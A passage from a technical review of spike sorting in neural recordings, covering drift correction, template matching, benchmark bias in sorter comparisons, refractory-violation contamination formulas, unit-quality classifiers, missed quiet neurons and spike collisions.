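On drifting recordings, all four methods found far fewer neurons, even though they again had the true spike times. The method modelled on Kilosort4's clustering produced especially many poor units. Kilosort4 itself clusters the spikes a second time after template matching, so this result applies to only one component of the sorter.

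To test template matching, the team gave four methods the true template of every neuron. When the tissue was still, they performed similarly, although the simplest was worse at finding small spikes. All four were much less accurate after drift correction. Template matching depends on subtracting each spike cleanly, so a small difference between the template and the interpolated spike leaves a remainder that can hide other spikes or be mistaken for one.

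### When the templates move with the tissue

Interpolating the whole recording also distorts its noise. A sorter could instead shift the templates, which contain much less noise. Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues tested this with the simplest of the four matching methods. They calculated shifted copies of every template in steps of 1 micrometre, up to 100 micrometres in either direction, and the method then used the copy that fitted the tissue's current position.

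Moving the templates gave almost the same accuracy as interpolating the recording, because a template calculated by interpolation still differed noticeably from the true template at the neuron's new position.

The team then gave the method the true template for every neuron at every position, which nobody could know in a real experiment. The results improved but remained worse than in still tissue. Better interpolation could therefore recover at most this improvement, and the rest of the loss would remain even with perfect templates. The team does not explain this remaining loss in detail, but a moving neuron spends part of the recording between contacts, where its largest signal is weaker, and two neurons may look more alike at some positions than at others.

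On still recordings, by contrast, using the true templates instead of estimating them from the data made no clear difference. The estimated templates were good enough even for neurons with few spikes. More precise templates would therefore help little when the tissue is still.

Drift is best prevented during the experiment. Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues recommend turning drift correction off if the estimated movement is below 10 micrometres, because interpolation may then do more harm than the movement. For larger movements, correction is still better than nothing. When Pachitariu and colleagues disabled drift correction in Kilosort4, its performance across their simulations fell sharply. Denser contacts also help, because they leave smaller gaps for the software to fill. In simulations by Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues, sorters lost fewer neurons to drift with a layout like that of Neuropixels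 2.0 than with the older one.

### Removing a step

Pachitariu and colleagues tested which steps of Kilosort4 mattered by switching them off one at a time and counting how many more neurons the sorter missed. Drift correction, template matching and the use of spike timing to decide which clusters to merge all had strong effects. The second round of clustering had a smaller but consistent effect.

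Two results surprised Kilosort4's developers. The simulated tissue moved by different amounts at different depths, but Kilosort4 did almost as well when it treated the movement as the same at all depths. It also did nearly as well when it ran the final clustering without first subtracting overlapping spikes from each spike. The developers suggest that some steps can repair problems left by others.

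Removing a step shows how much the finished sorter depends on it, while giving the step perfect input shows how much error it makes by itself. If two steps can each correct the same problem, removing either one does little harm, and a developer could wrongly conclude that neither matters. A step that fails badly on its own may also cause little damage in a finished sorter if a later step repairs its errors. Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. Developers need both experiments to know which faults are worth fixing.

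### Lupin and the home advantage

Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues used their results to build a new sorter, Lupin, from the best method for each step. It combines matched filtering from Kilosort, a clustering algorithm from MountainSort and a template-matching method from YASS, which the SpikeForest team had been unable to run properly. The YASS method had separated overlapping spikes better than the other three template-matching methods.

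Lupin beat Kilosort4 and the team's other two sorters on their simulated Neuropixels 1.0 recordings, both with and without drift. It found more neurons and returned fewer false positive units. Every sorter did much worse with drift, and Kilosort4's false positives increased the most.

The team calls Lupin's success "somewhat expected", because they chose its components using recordings from the same generator that made the final test recordings. The final recordings had different random neurons and spike times, so Lupin was not tuned to those individual recordings, but it could still have been tuned to the generator's simple noise and its formula for spike shapes. In its assessment of the first version of *Opening the black box*, the journal *eLife* criticised the test data as not diverse enough. The revised version includes simulations of four other probe layouts, still made with the same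 generator. On these, Lupin performed about as well as Kilosort4 and produced fewer false positive and redundant units.

The revised version also includes three real recordings. These have no ground truth, so the team used automatic tools to label units as good, mixed or noise. Lupin had a clear lead on the original simulations, but by this measure it roughly tied with Kilosort4 on the real recordings, finding about as many good units and fewer noise units. Two of the tools had been tuned on units from Kilosort4, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

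KIASORT, another recent sorter, fits the same pattern. In its paper's simulations, it did about as well as Kilosort4 when there was no drift or when all neurons moved together, and better when neurons moved separately. Its developers designed it to track each neuron separately.

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SpikeForest | A team that included developers of four of the ten sorters | No overall winner |
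| Simulations of Pachitariu and colleagues | Kilosort's developers | Kilosort4 first |
| Allen Institute hybrids | A team that developed neither of the two sorters | Kilosort4 ahead of Kilosort2.5 |
| Simulations of Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues | Lupin's developers | Lupin first |
| Simulations of *KIASORT* | *KIASORT*'s developers | *KIASORT* ahead when neurons drift separately, otherwise about equal to Kilosort4 |

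Developers can win on their own tests without cheating. They build a simulation around the problem they consider most important and design a sorter to solve that problem. If the sorter loses, they keep working on it, so the published version has usually already done well on the test. Tuning the rival's detection threshold, as the Kilosort4 paper and *KIASORT* both did, removes only a small part of this advantage.

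A win of this kind can still reflect a real improvement. Kilosort4's lead over Kilosort2.5 is the best-supported result in the table, because Buccino and colleagues replicated it on recordings that Kilosort's developers did not make. Lupin's lead over Kilosort4 has not yet been confirmed this way. A good next step would be to test both sorters on hybrid recordings built by a group with no sorter of its own, starting from the same drift-corrected data. Otherwise Lupin, which uses DREDge, could benefit from a shared drift model.

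## Estimating contamination without ground truth

In an ordinary experiment, nobody knows when each neuron fired, so experimenters have to judge a sorter's units by internal quality metrics, which software computes from only the recording and the sorter's output. These scores determine how much of the data they keep. The Allen Institute's *Unit Quality Metrics*, a guide to one public collection of Neuropixels recordings, reports 99,180 units from 58 experiments, of which only 40,010 meet its default limits on three metrics.

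### What each metric measures

| Metric | What it measures | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractory violations | Spikes too close together to come from one neuron | False spikes and merges | Merges of neurons that fire at different times |
| Isolation distance, L-ratio | Separation between the unit's spikes and all others | False and missed spikes where clusters overlap | Merges inside the unit |
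| SNR | Spike size relative to noise | Units with spikes so small that noise or other neurons can mimic them | Merges of neurons with large spikes |
| Amplitude cutoff | Estimated share of spikes below the detection threshold | Missed small spikes | Spikes lost for reasons other than size |
| Presence ratio | Share of the session in which the unit fires | Splits and losses caused by drift | Losses spread evenly over the session |

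Isolation distance and L-ratio both use the features that describe each spike's shape, such as its principal components. If a unit's spikes have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the squared distance of any spike $x$ from the unit's centre is

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, the scaled distance that Harris and colleagues used to judge the operators' boundaries. Software packages such as *SpikeMetrics* use it to compute the isolation distance. For a unit with $n$ spikes, the isolation distance is the value of $D^2$ for the $n$-th closest spike outside the unit. An ellipsoid that grows from the unit's centre until it reaches that spike contains $n$ outside spikes. A large value means the other spikes are far away.

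The L-ratio adds up the outside spikes, giving more weight to close ones:

$$L_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \notin \text{unit}} \Big[1 - F\big(D^2(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

$F$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. A spike outside the cluster adds almost 1 to the sum if it lies near the cluster's centre and almost nothing if it is far away, so a low L-ratio indicates good separation. Both metrics work best when the cluster is roughly Gaussian, and Rey and colleagues warn that metrics with such assumptions are less useful when the assumptions fail.

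Neither metric is a good test for merges. If a sorter puts two similar neurons into one unit, the second neuron's spikes no longer count as outside spikes, and both scores usually improve.

The Allen Institute advises against using SNR for Neuropixels recordings, because it uses only one contact although a spike often reaches a dozen or more, and because drift can change it dramatically even when the unit stays equally well isolated. Definitions of SNR also vary. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* measures a spike from its lowest point to its highest. With 10 microvolts of noise, a spike that swings from −80 to +20 microvolts has an SNR of 10 by that definition, but 8 if it is measured from zero to its lowest point.

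The amplitude cutoff estimates how many of a unit's spikes were too small to detect. *Quality Metrics to Accompany Spike Sorting of Extracellular Signals* (Hill, Mehta and Kleinfeld, 2011) fits a Gaussian curve to the sizes of the unit's spikes and calculates how much of the curve lies below the detection threshold. If the sizes average 100 microvolts with a standard deviation of 20, a threshold of 60 misses about 2% of the spikes. If drift reduces the average to 70, the same threshold misses about 31%.

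The Allen Institute's version assumes that the distribution of spike sizes is symmetrical and uses the upper tail to estimate how many spikes are missing from the lower tail. If the most common size is also the smallest, the software can't make an estimate and assigns a value of 0.5, as it did for 15% of the units. Drift usually breaks the symmetry, so the estimate is least reliable in recordings with drift, where missed spikes are a particular concern.

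Presence ratio can reveal a neuron that drifts out of range or whose spikes the sorter assigns to a different unit partway through the session. In the Allen Institute's collection, 83% of units fired during more than 90% of the session. But a neuron that fires only while the animal runs will have a low presence ratio even if the sorter finds every spike.

### From refractory violations to contamination

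Refractory violations are the most direct evidence of contamination. A neuron cannot fire twice within its refractory period, so at least one spike in every violating pair is false. But most false spikes cause no violation, because they don't fall close to a true one. To estimate contamination, experimenters must calculate how many false spikes would produce the observed number of violations.

Hill and colleagues derive the relationship for a unit with $N$ spikes in a recording of $T$ seconds. Let $f$ be the unit's contamination, so that $N(1-f)$ spikes are true and $Nf$ are foreign. If the refractory period is $\tau$, a foreign spike causes a violation when it falls within $\tau$ before or after a true one. These windows add up to $2\tau N(1-f)$ seconds. If the foreign spikes are independent of the true ones, they occur in the windows at their average rate of $Nf/T$ per second, and the expected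 number of violations is

$$r = \frac{2\tau N^2 f(1-f)}{T}.$$

Solving for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\sqrt{1-\frac{2rT}{\tau N^2}}\right).$$

The equation has a second solution, because a unit with 80% foreign spikes produces as many violations as one with 20%. The formula uses the smaller solution because the neuron with the most spikes counts as the unit's true neuron.

Some sorters have a brief dead time after each spike during which they cannot register another. For these, $\tau$ must be the refractory period minus the dead time. In an example from Hill and colleagues, a unit fires 10,000 spikes in 1,000 seconds, with a refractory period of 3 milliseconds and a dead time of 1 millisecond. Twenty violations, or 0.2% of the spikes, then imply contamination of about 5%.

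The formula assumes that all foreign spikes come from one neuron. If they come from many, they can also violate each other's refractory periods. Llobet and colleagues (2022) derived a formula for the extreme case in which every foreign spike has a different source. In the notation used here, the version in SpikeInterface's *Inter-spike-interval (ISI) violations* is

$$f = 1-\sqrt{1-\frac{rT}{\tau N^2}}.$$

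For lightly contaminated units the two formulas nearly agree. If the first gives 5.3%, the second gives 5.1%.

### A half-foreign unit that passes the usual limits

Suppose a sorter merges two unrelated neurons that each fire 2.5 times a second for an hour, with a refractory period of 3 milliseconds. The unit has 18,000 spikes, 9,000 from each neuron. The windows extending 3 milliseconds either side of the first neuron's spikes add up to 9,000 × 6 milliseconds, or 54 seconds. At 2.5 spikes a second, the second neuron fires about 135 times within those windows, and each of these spikes is a refractory violation. Violations therefore make up about 0.75% of the unit's spikes, although half of its spikes come from a second neuron.

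A common rule accepts units with fewer than 1% violations, and this unit passes. Vincent and Economo (2024), in *Assessing Cross-Contamination in Spike-Sorted Electrophysiology Data*, report that published studies typically set the limit somewhere between 0.1 and 1%. What such a limit permits depends on how often the unit fires. If two independent neurons contribute equally to a unit that fires $R$ times a second, the expected share of violations is

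$$\frac{r}{N} = \frac{\tau R}{2}.$$

With a refractory period of 3 milliseconds, a unit in which half the spikes are foreign will usually pass the 1% rule if it fires fewer than 6.7 times a second. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations* counted intervals under 2 milliseconds as violations. Its strictest analysis allowed up to 2% of intervals to be violations and required an SNR above 10. By the same calculation, a half-foreign unit will usually pass that violation limit if it fires fewer than 20 times a second.

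*High-density electrode recordings reveal strong and specific connections between retinal ganglion cells* used a much stricter limit of 0.05% violations within 1.5 milliseconds and required an isolation distance above 10. A unit in which half the spikes were foreign could still meet the violation limit if it fired less than about 0.7 times a second.

Dividing by the firing rate removes this problem, but the result needs careful interpretation. SpikeInterface offers the ratio

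$$C = \frac{rT}{2N^2\tau},$$

and the Allen Institute's default limit for it is 0.5. The merged unit scores 135 × 3,600 / (2 × 18,000² × 0.003) = 0.25, half the permitted value.

The limit is even weaker than this example suggests. Substituting the expected number of violations for two independent neurons into the ratio gives $C = f(1-f)$, which is never higher than 0.25. If the foreign spikes come from many neurons, the ratio is $f - f^2/2$, which approaches 0.5 only when nearly every spike comes from a different neuron. On average, then, no mixture of independent neurons with steady firing rates exceeds the default limit. The limit mostly removes units whose neurons tend to fire together, along with some that have unusually many violations by chance.

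The Allen Institute's guide calls the limit "quite permissive" and interprets a value of 0.5 as foreign spikes occurring at about half the rate of true ones. At that rate, about one third of the unit's spikes would be foreign, but the formulas give a ratio of only 0.22 to 0.28 for that much contamination. The ratio does approximate contamination when values are small, and a limit of 0.1 would correspond to about 11% contamination.

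Buccino and colleagues kept the violation limit of 0.5 in the institute's current pipeline, with limits of 0.1 for amplitude cutoff and 0.8 for presence ratio. By August 2025, more than 700,000 units had met all three limits. Many may be clean, but meeting the violation limit is weak evidence that they are.

Magland and colleagues divide the number of violations by the number expected from random firing, which gives values twice as high. In their version, the merged unit scores 0.5 and random spikes score 1. Anyone who borrows a limit from another study therefore has to check which version that study used.

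The recording contains enough information to reject the merged unit. Its 135 violations imply 50% contamination by the formula for one foreign neuron and 29% by the formula for many. An experimenter who used either formula with a limit of 10% would discard the unit.

### Neurons that are not independent

The accuracy of the formulas depends on when the two neurons fire relative to each other. The estimate is too low if they tend to fire at different times, because there are fewer violations than expected, and too high if they tend to fire together. The table compares three versions of the merged unit. In all three, each neuron fires 9,000 spikes in the hour, so half the unit's spikes are foreign.

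| When the neurons fire | Expected violations | Share of spikes | Ratio $C$ | Estimate for one foreign neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in each half-hour | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Both throughout the hour | 135 | 0.75% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Both in the same half-hour | 270 | 1.5% | 0.5 | No solution |

The first case can arise when drift carries one neuron away from a contact and brings a similar one near it. According to the Allen Institute's guide, a merge of neurons active at different times would be hard to detect but should be rare. Such merges may be more common in the hippocampus, where two neighbouring neurons that fire when the animal is in different places would produce few violations if merged.

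Vincent and Economo include these effects by replacing the constant rates with rates that vary over time. They simulated three units with the same firing rate and share of violations, and varied only how the true and foreign spikes coincided. The actual contamination ranged from 13% to 36%.

Sorting software can also remove some of the violations. Suppose the sorter has a dead time of 1 millisecond that the experimenter doesn't know about. The merged unit then has only about 90 violations, and the formula, applied with the full 3 milliseconds, gives a contamination of 21% when the true value is still 50%.

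Deleting the violating spikes is worse. Removing one spike from each violating pair would leave about 17,865 spikes and no violations, but about half of the remaining spikes would still be foreign. Vincent and Economo warn against this practice because it makes the test useless without making the unit noticeably cleaner.

### Single units and whole data sets

Even when the neurons are independent, the number of violations varies by chance. For the merged unit, the standard deviation is about 12. If the unit had 120 violations instead of 135, the formula for one foreign neuron would give a contamination of 33%, and with 150 violations the formula would have no solution.

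The problem is greatest for neurons that fire rarely, because the expected number of refractory-period violations grows with the square of the number of spikes. A unit with 720 spikes in an hour, half of which come from other neurons, would be expected to have 0.2 violations and has about an 80% chance of having none. Requiring zero violations would therefore select units for low firing rates rather than low contamination. It would also discard most of the data, since only 14% of the units in the Allen Institute's collection have no violations.

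Vincent and Economo measured how much this uncertainty matters by simulating spike trains with known contamination. Their estimates for single units were typically off by 2 percentage points in 12-hour recordings and by 13 points in ten-minute recordings. But the estimates were too high about as often as they were too low, so the errors largely cancelled out across many units. For groups of 1,000 units, the estimated mean contamination was typically within 2 points of the true value and the median within 3, even with ten-minute recordings.

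An hour of recording was enough to estimate one unit's contamination to within about a fifth of its true value only if the unit fired more than five times a second. Units that fired once or twice a second required hundreds of minutes.

Vincent and Economo then applied the method to 12 public data sets of mouse recordings. In their table, the median contamination in each data set ranged from 3.1% to 50.0% and averaged 12.9%. The means were mostly higher, averaging 24.1%. In the largest set, with 33,997 units, the median was 4.0% and the mean 25.1%, so a large group of clean units coexisted with a smaller group of badly contaminated ones. Contamination had no obvious relationship with the type of probe or sorter.

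The highest median is also one of the least certain. The experiment had no repeated trials, so Vincent and Economo couldn't calculate how each unit's firing rate changed over time and used the formula for constant rates. If the neurons' firing rates rose and fell together in that recording, the formula would overestimate contamination. On the other hand, the estimate excludes units that the original experimenters had labelled as mixtures of several neurons. The data sets are also hard to compare, because some research groups may have removed poor units before publication and others may not have.

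Vincent and Economo didn't know the layout of every probe, so they used units from anywhere in the recording to represent the foreign neurons' activity. Real contamination comes mostly from neighbours. If neighbours tend to be active together more than distant neurons do, the estimates for whole data sets will be too high. Averaging over more units won't correct this, because it removes chance errors but not a bias that all the units share. The simulations can't show whether this happens, because they also left out the neurons' positions.

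To decide whether to accept a single unit, *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* uses a test that accounts for chance. A unit passes only if it has few enough violations to give 90% confidence that its contamination is below 10%. The test tries many possible refractory periods, and the unit passes if it meets this standard for any of them. The merged unit would fail by a wide margin, because it has 135 violations within 3 milliseconds and 10% contamination would produce only about 49.

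This strictness also excludes many clean units that fire rarely. With a refractory period of 3 milliseconds and an hour of recording, a unit with no violations has to fire about 1.1 times a second before we can be 90% confident that its contamination is below the limit. Using a fixed percentage of violations instead would accept many contaminated slow units. Changing the limit reduces one error but increases the other, and the surest way to reduce both is to record for longer.

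### Metrics compared with true accuracy

The SpikeForest team (Magland and colleagues) used ground truth to check whether internal metrics predict a unit's accuracy. They ran five sorters on simulated tetrode recordings and compared each unit's accuracy with its SNR, its firing rate and the logarithm of its violation ratio. They included only units with an SNR of at least 5.

| Sorter | SNR | Firing rate | Violation ratio |
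|---|---|---|---|
| IronClust | Predictive | Much less predictive | Predictive |
| KiloSort | Predictive | Predictive | Not predictive |
| SpyKING CIRCUS | Predictive | Predictive | Not predictive |
| KiloSort2 | Not predictive | Predictive | Not predictive |
| MountainSort4 | Not predictive | Predictive | Not predictive |

The violation ratio, the metric most directly linked to false spikes, predicted accuracy for only one of the five sorters. A limit that works well for one sorter's units may therefore be of little use for another's. For every sorter, a weighted sum of the three metrics predicted accuracy better than any single metric.

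These results are preliminary because they come from one set of simulations, and the relationships could differ in real tissue or on larger probes. A weighted sum of three metrics always fits the units used to choose its weights at least as well as any one of them does alone, so its advantage would be more convincing if it held on new recordings.

Violations predicted accuracy poorly partly because accuracy counts missed spikes as errors, while violations can only reveal false spikes. A unit with half of its neuron's spikes and no others has no violations but an accuracy of 0.5. If most of the errors in these simulations were missed spikes, the violation ratio could have predicted precision well and accuracy badly.

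A sorter can also weaken the metric by using the same information. Kilosort4 uses spike timing to help decide which clusters to merge, so it may already have ruled out the merges that would have caused many violations. The merges that remain are more likely to be ones the metric cannot detect either.

### The case for the metrics and for trained classifiers

Many violations are good evidence that a unit is contaminated, but a unit with few violations may be contaminated too. Hill and colleagues argue that estimated error rates are worth publishing even when the assumptions behind them don't hold exactly, because readers learn more from them than from a statement that the study included only well-isolated units. Readers can compare the estimate with the size of the claimed effect. In a simulation by Hill and colleagues, 20% contamination from a neuron with a different preferred stimulus gave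 a unit a false second peak in its responses. If a recorded unit had a second peak of that size and an estimated contamination of 20%, the peak would be weak evidence that the neuron itself responds to a second stimulus.

Hill and colleagues also recommend combining two estimates of contamination. Besides counting violations, they fit Gaussian distributions to pairs of clusters and calculate the probability that each spike belongs to the other cluster. For one example unit, they estimated 2.6% false spikes from the overlap between clusters and 12% from the violations. They report the larger figure, in case the other method has missed some false spikes.

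Experimenters can also use the metrics to check whether a conclusion depends on poorly isolated units. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations* divided its neurons into three equal groups by isolation quality and repeated the main analyses in each group. This check requires only that the metrics rank units roughly correctly, which is easier than estimating each unit's contamination.

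Several newer tools combine many metrics automatically. *SpikeCleaner* (Zutshi, Berezhnoi and colleagues, 2026) labels units by fixed rules for firing rate, spike timing and waveform shape. *UnitRefine* (2025) instead trains classifiers on units that human experts have labelled. In Buccino and colleagues' pipeline, one UnitRefine classifier separates noise from neural activity, and a second then divides the neural units into single neurons and mixtures.

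According to *UnitRefine*, its classifiers matched human performance on recordings from several species, including mice, monkeys and human patients. In a large data set of recordings from across much of the mouse brain, they doubled the number of units classified as single neurons and improved predictions of behaviour from neural activity. SpikeInterface's *Automatic labeling units after spike sorting* recommends running *UnitRefine* and another tool, Bombcell, as a standard step.

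Classifiers of this kind can find combinations of metrics that fixed limits miss, and they apply the same standard to every recording, whereas human operators differ in how cautious they are. But the classifiers' training labels are human judgements, not true spike times. According to SpikeInterface's description of the classifier that separates noise from neurons, the people who labelled the units agreed 80% of the time. Experts can also make the same mistake. Bursts hid the contamination of the unit with 43.4% false spikes, and a classifier trained on similar judgements could learn to accept such units.

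Better predictions of behaviour are useful evidence because they don't depend on the experts' labels, but they don't show that the additional units are single neurons. A unit that merges two neurons can still carry information about behaviour, so adding it may improve the predictions even though it is wrongly labelled as a single neuron.

*Power Pixels*, another processing pipeline, runs three automatic labelling methods and shows their results beside Kilosort's own label, and a person makes the final decision. Disagreement between the methods can help that person find doubtful units, but all the methods may accept the same contaminated unit.

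Contamination estimates did not reveal the neurons that Kilosort2.5 missed in the Allen Institute's hybrid benchmark. Similarly, a classifier that labels a sorter's units cannot detect neurons for which the sorter produced no unit.

Buccino and colleagues note that their hybrid recordings could also be used to compare methods for accepting and rejecting units. For each added neuron, researchers could check whether a classifier accepted the matching unit and how many of that unit's spikes were false. This would measure the classifier's errors against known spike times instead of expert opinion, at least for neurons that resemble the added ones.

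## Missed neurons and lost coincident spikes

Quality metrics miss neurons that have no unit. They are also poor at revealing spikes that disappear whenever two neurons fire together, because each unit can look clean and nearly complete on its own. To find such losses, researchers need to know how many neurons were present or compare units with one another.

### Why the number of units levels off

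Experimenters usually find fewer than a tenth of the neurons within range of an electrode, and Rey and colleagues list several possible reasons. The electrode may damage neurons during insertion, the probe's material may block some signals, and many neurons may rarely fire. Pedreira and colleagues tested whether spike sorting was also a cause.

The test used 95 simulated ten-minute recordings from a single electrode, each with 2 to 20 neurons on a background of noise and fainter multiunit activity. Three expert operators sorted them with Wave_clus, a program that clusters spikes automatically and lets the user adjust the result. A neuron counted as found if a sorted unit contained at least half of the neuron's spikes and at least half of the unit's spikes came from that neuron. Units that failed this test counted as false positives.

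| Neurons in the simulation | Neurons found (average) | False positive units (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 2.5 |

The number of neurons found stopped rising at roughly eight to ten, though the averages are uneven because there were only five simulations for each number of neurons. With 20 neurons, the operators reported about 11 units on average, so at least nine neurons had no unit of their own. The team concluded that most of the missing neurons had merged with others. They got very similar results with a different sorter, KlustaKwik.

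The operators were worst at finding neurons that fired less than once every two seconds. In the most crowded simulations, they missed about 80% of these neurons, compared with about 50% of those that fired faster. Neurons that fire often supply most of the spikes, so they largely determine which waveform features the sorter uses, and those features may not distinguish a neuron that rarely fires. Its few spikes then end up in a larger cluster nearby.

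A merge of this kind can easily pass the usual checks. Suppose a sorter merges a neuron that fires twice a second with a neighbour that fires once every five seconds. In ten minutes the unit collects 1,200 spikes from the first and 120 from the second, so its contamination is 9%. With a refractory period of 3 milliseconds, we would expect only one or two refractory violations. The unit records the busier neuron fairly well, but nothing in it suggests that the other neuron exists.

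Real recordings are harder to sort in some respects. The simulations contained no overlapping spikes, and their slowest neurons fired once every ten seconds, while some real neurons fire less than half as often. But a single electrode gives a sorter much less information than a modern probe. Pedreira and colleagues describe a recording with a 54-contact probe where researchers found eight units using four adjacent contacts and ten using all of them. Seven units were the same both times, and the eighth turned out to be three neurons.

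Even modern probes miss many neurons. *Ultra high density Neuropixels probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings* (2025) reports that a probe with smaller, more densely packed contacts more than doubled the number of neurons found in mouse visual cortex.

### Finding a tenth of the nearby neurons

Laquitaine, Imbeni and colleagues (2025) simulated recordings from an entire circuit of rat somatosensory cortex, using the detailed model described in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*. They placed a virtual Neuropixels 1.0 probe and a denser probe in the model and recorded spontaneous activity and responses to stimuli. In *Spike sorting biases and information loss in a detailed cortical model*, they report that modern sorters isolated about 10% of the neurons within 50 micrometres of the probe.

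This agrees with the shortfall that Rey and colleagues describe, but it is far below the three quarters to nine tenths that Kilosort4 found in other benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly used neurons that somebody had already sorted, whereas the circuit model includes every neuron in the tissue, however faint or quiet. A sorter could therefore do well on a hybrid benchmark and still miss most of the neurons around the probe.

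The team also measured how well the sorted activity distinguished between stimuli. Having only a tenth of the neurons made no difference by itself. But the sorters found some neurons more readily than others, depending on the neuron's firing rate, the spatial extent of its spike, its cortical layer, and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. These biases reduced the ability to distinguish stimuli by nearly half.

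A random tenth of a large population still contains each kind of neuron in roughly the right proportion. But if a sorter systematically misses one kind, the information those neurons carry is lost, and recording more neurons with the same bias won't recover it. The estimated size of the loss comes from one model and depends on how that model's neurons represent the stimuli. The measurement is hard to repeat in real tissue because it requires the activity of the neurons that the sorter missed.

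### Overestimated firing rates

Missing the quiet neurons also makes the brain look more active than it is. Suppose 100 neurons lie near a probe. Ten fire five times a second and 90 fire once every 20 seconds, so their average rate is about 0.55 spikes a second. A sorter that finds only the ten busy neurons gives an average of 5, about nine times the true rate, even if it sorts all of their spikes perfectly. If it also assigns all the other neurons' spikes to those ten, the average rises to 5.45.

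The error in the average firing rate depends mostly on how many neurons are nearly silent. Pedreira and colleagues simulated neurons that all fired between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Missing 80% of the slow neurons and 50% of the fast ones in those simulations would raise the average rate by only about 10%.

*Optimal localist and distributed coding of spatiotemporal spike patterns* (2018) argues that published firing rates are probably much too high, because sorters need tens of spikes from a neuron before they can form a cluster for it. Experimenters add to the bias when they look for stimuli that produce strong responses or move the electrode towards the most responsive cells. The true average across neurons could be below one spike a second.

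Missed neurons can also distort estimates of how selectively neurons respond. *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* (2015) fits a statistical distribution to the share of stimuli that excite each neuron in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. Some studies suggest that there are up to ten silent neurons for every recorded one. Adding that many to the hippocampus data gives a fit in which the average neuron responds to only about one stimulus in 8,000. Ten is a high estimate, but the calculation shows how strongly the result depends on cells the electrodes never registered.

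### Recall when two neurons fire together

A sorter can find a neuron and still lose its spikes when a neighbour fires at nearly the same time. *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?* measured this loss in simulated recordings. The researchers collected all true spikes from different neurons that fell within 2 milliseconds of each other. They then calculated the sorter's recall on these spikes for each lag between the two spikes and each degree of similarity between the neurons' templates. They defined similarity as

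$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert w_j \rVert},$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the two templates, each written as one long list of voltages. The value is 1 if the templates have the same shape, about 0 if they have little in common, and negative if one tends to go up where the other goes down.

| Sorters | How they assign spikes | Spikes that nearly coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Kilosort 1 and 2 | Template matching | Recovered well, even when templates were similar |
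| SpyKING CIRCUS | Template matching | Recovered well, but slightly worse when templates were similar |
| Tridesclous, YASS, Kilosort 3 | Template matching | Often missed, even when templates differed |
| HDSort | Template matching without a step for resolving overlaps | Often missed, and quickly worse as templates became more similar |
| HerdingSpikes, IronClust | Clustering | Poor overall |

Template matching generally helps with overlapping spikes, but template-matching sorters vary widely in how well they handle them, so the details of the method matter too. Kilosort 3 did worse than its predecessors, although its developers said the matching step was unchanged. The researchers suspected that small differences in filtering or in the templates were responsible.

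All the sorters did poorly when two neurons' templates had negative similarity. One neuron's positive voltage then cancels part of the other's negative peak on some contacts, which can make the combined event too small to detect.

Average scores hardly reflect these losses. Most of the sorters had an average accuracy of about 0.95. If two independent neurons each fire five times a second, only about 0.5% of one neuron's spikes fall within half a millisecond of a spike from the other. A sorter could lose all of these spikes and still have a recall of 99.5%, but an experimenter would then find no synchrony between the two neurons at that timescale.

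The simulations also covered firing rates from 5 to 15 spikes a second and correlations between neurons from 0 to 20%. For every sorter except YASS, recall at a given lag stayed about the same. But faster or more synchronous firing produces more coincidences, so the same recall means more lost spikes. The simulations were simple in other ways, with few neurons and independent noise on each contact. How often these errors occur in real tissue also depends on whether neurons that fire together have similar templates. In the retina, neurons of the same type often fire together but tend to be spaced apart, which should make their templates easier to distinguish.

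### How lost spikes create and hide correlations

To study how two neurons interact, experimenters often use a cross-correlogram, a histogram of the delays between one unit's spikes and the other's. If the neurons fire independently, the histogram should be flat. A peak near zero suggests that they tend to fire together, perhaps because they are connected or receive the same input.

Pillow and colleagues examined cross-correlograms for 338 pairs of neighbouring neurons in the primate retina, whose spikes they had sorted by clustering. Many pairs had a broad peak extending about 5 milliseconds either side of zero, with a sharp notch within about 1 millisecond of zero. Taken literally, the notch would mean that the neurons often fired close together in time but less often at exactly the same time.

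Several facts indicate that the notch was a sorting error. Recordings from inside the cells show no such notch, and its width matches the time over which two spikes overlap. It was also deeper when the second neuron's spikes were larger and so distorted the first neuron's waveform more. The team then sorted the data with binary pursuit, a template-matching method that adds or removes spikes one at a time to improve the fit to the recording. This method found additional spikes for every neuron, most of them overlapping with others, and largely corrected the notch. Hall, Herzfeld and Lisberger later built a sorter around the same idea, described in *Evaluation and resolution of many challenges of neural spike sorting*.

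Lost coincidences also distort the cross-correlogram at delays where the spikes don't overlap. Bar-Gad, Ritov and colleagues call this the shadowing effect in *Failure in identification of overlapping spikes from multiple neuron activity* (2001). For example, suppose two independent neurons, 1 and 2, fire with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ in any given 1-millisecond bin, and the sorter loses both spikes whenever they fall in the same bin but makes no other errors.

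A spike from neuron 2 then survives only if neuron 1 was silent in that bin. Because neuron 1 did not fire, it did not enter a refractory period at that moment, so it is slightly more likely than usual to fire in the next few milliseconds. Neuron 2, however, has just fired and is refractory, so it can't fire again and cause the sorter to lose neuron 1's next spike. Both effects increase the number of recorded spikes from neuron 1 shortly after a spike from neuron 2. For any delay $t$ other than zero, the probability of finding one is

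$$c(t) = \frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\,\big(1-a_1(t)\big)\big(1-a_2(t)\big),$$

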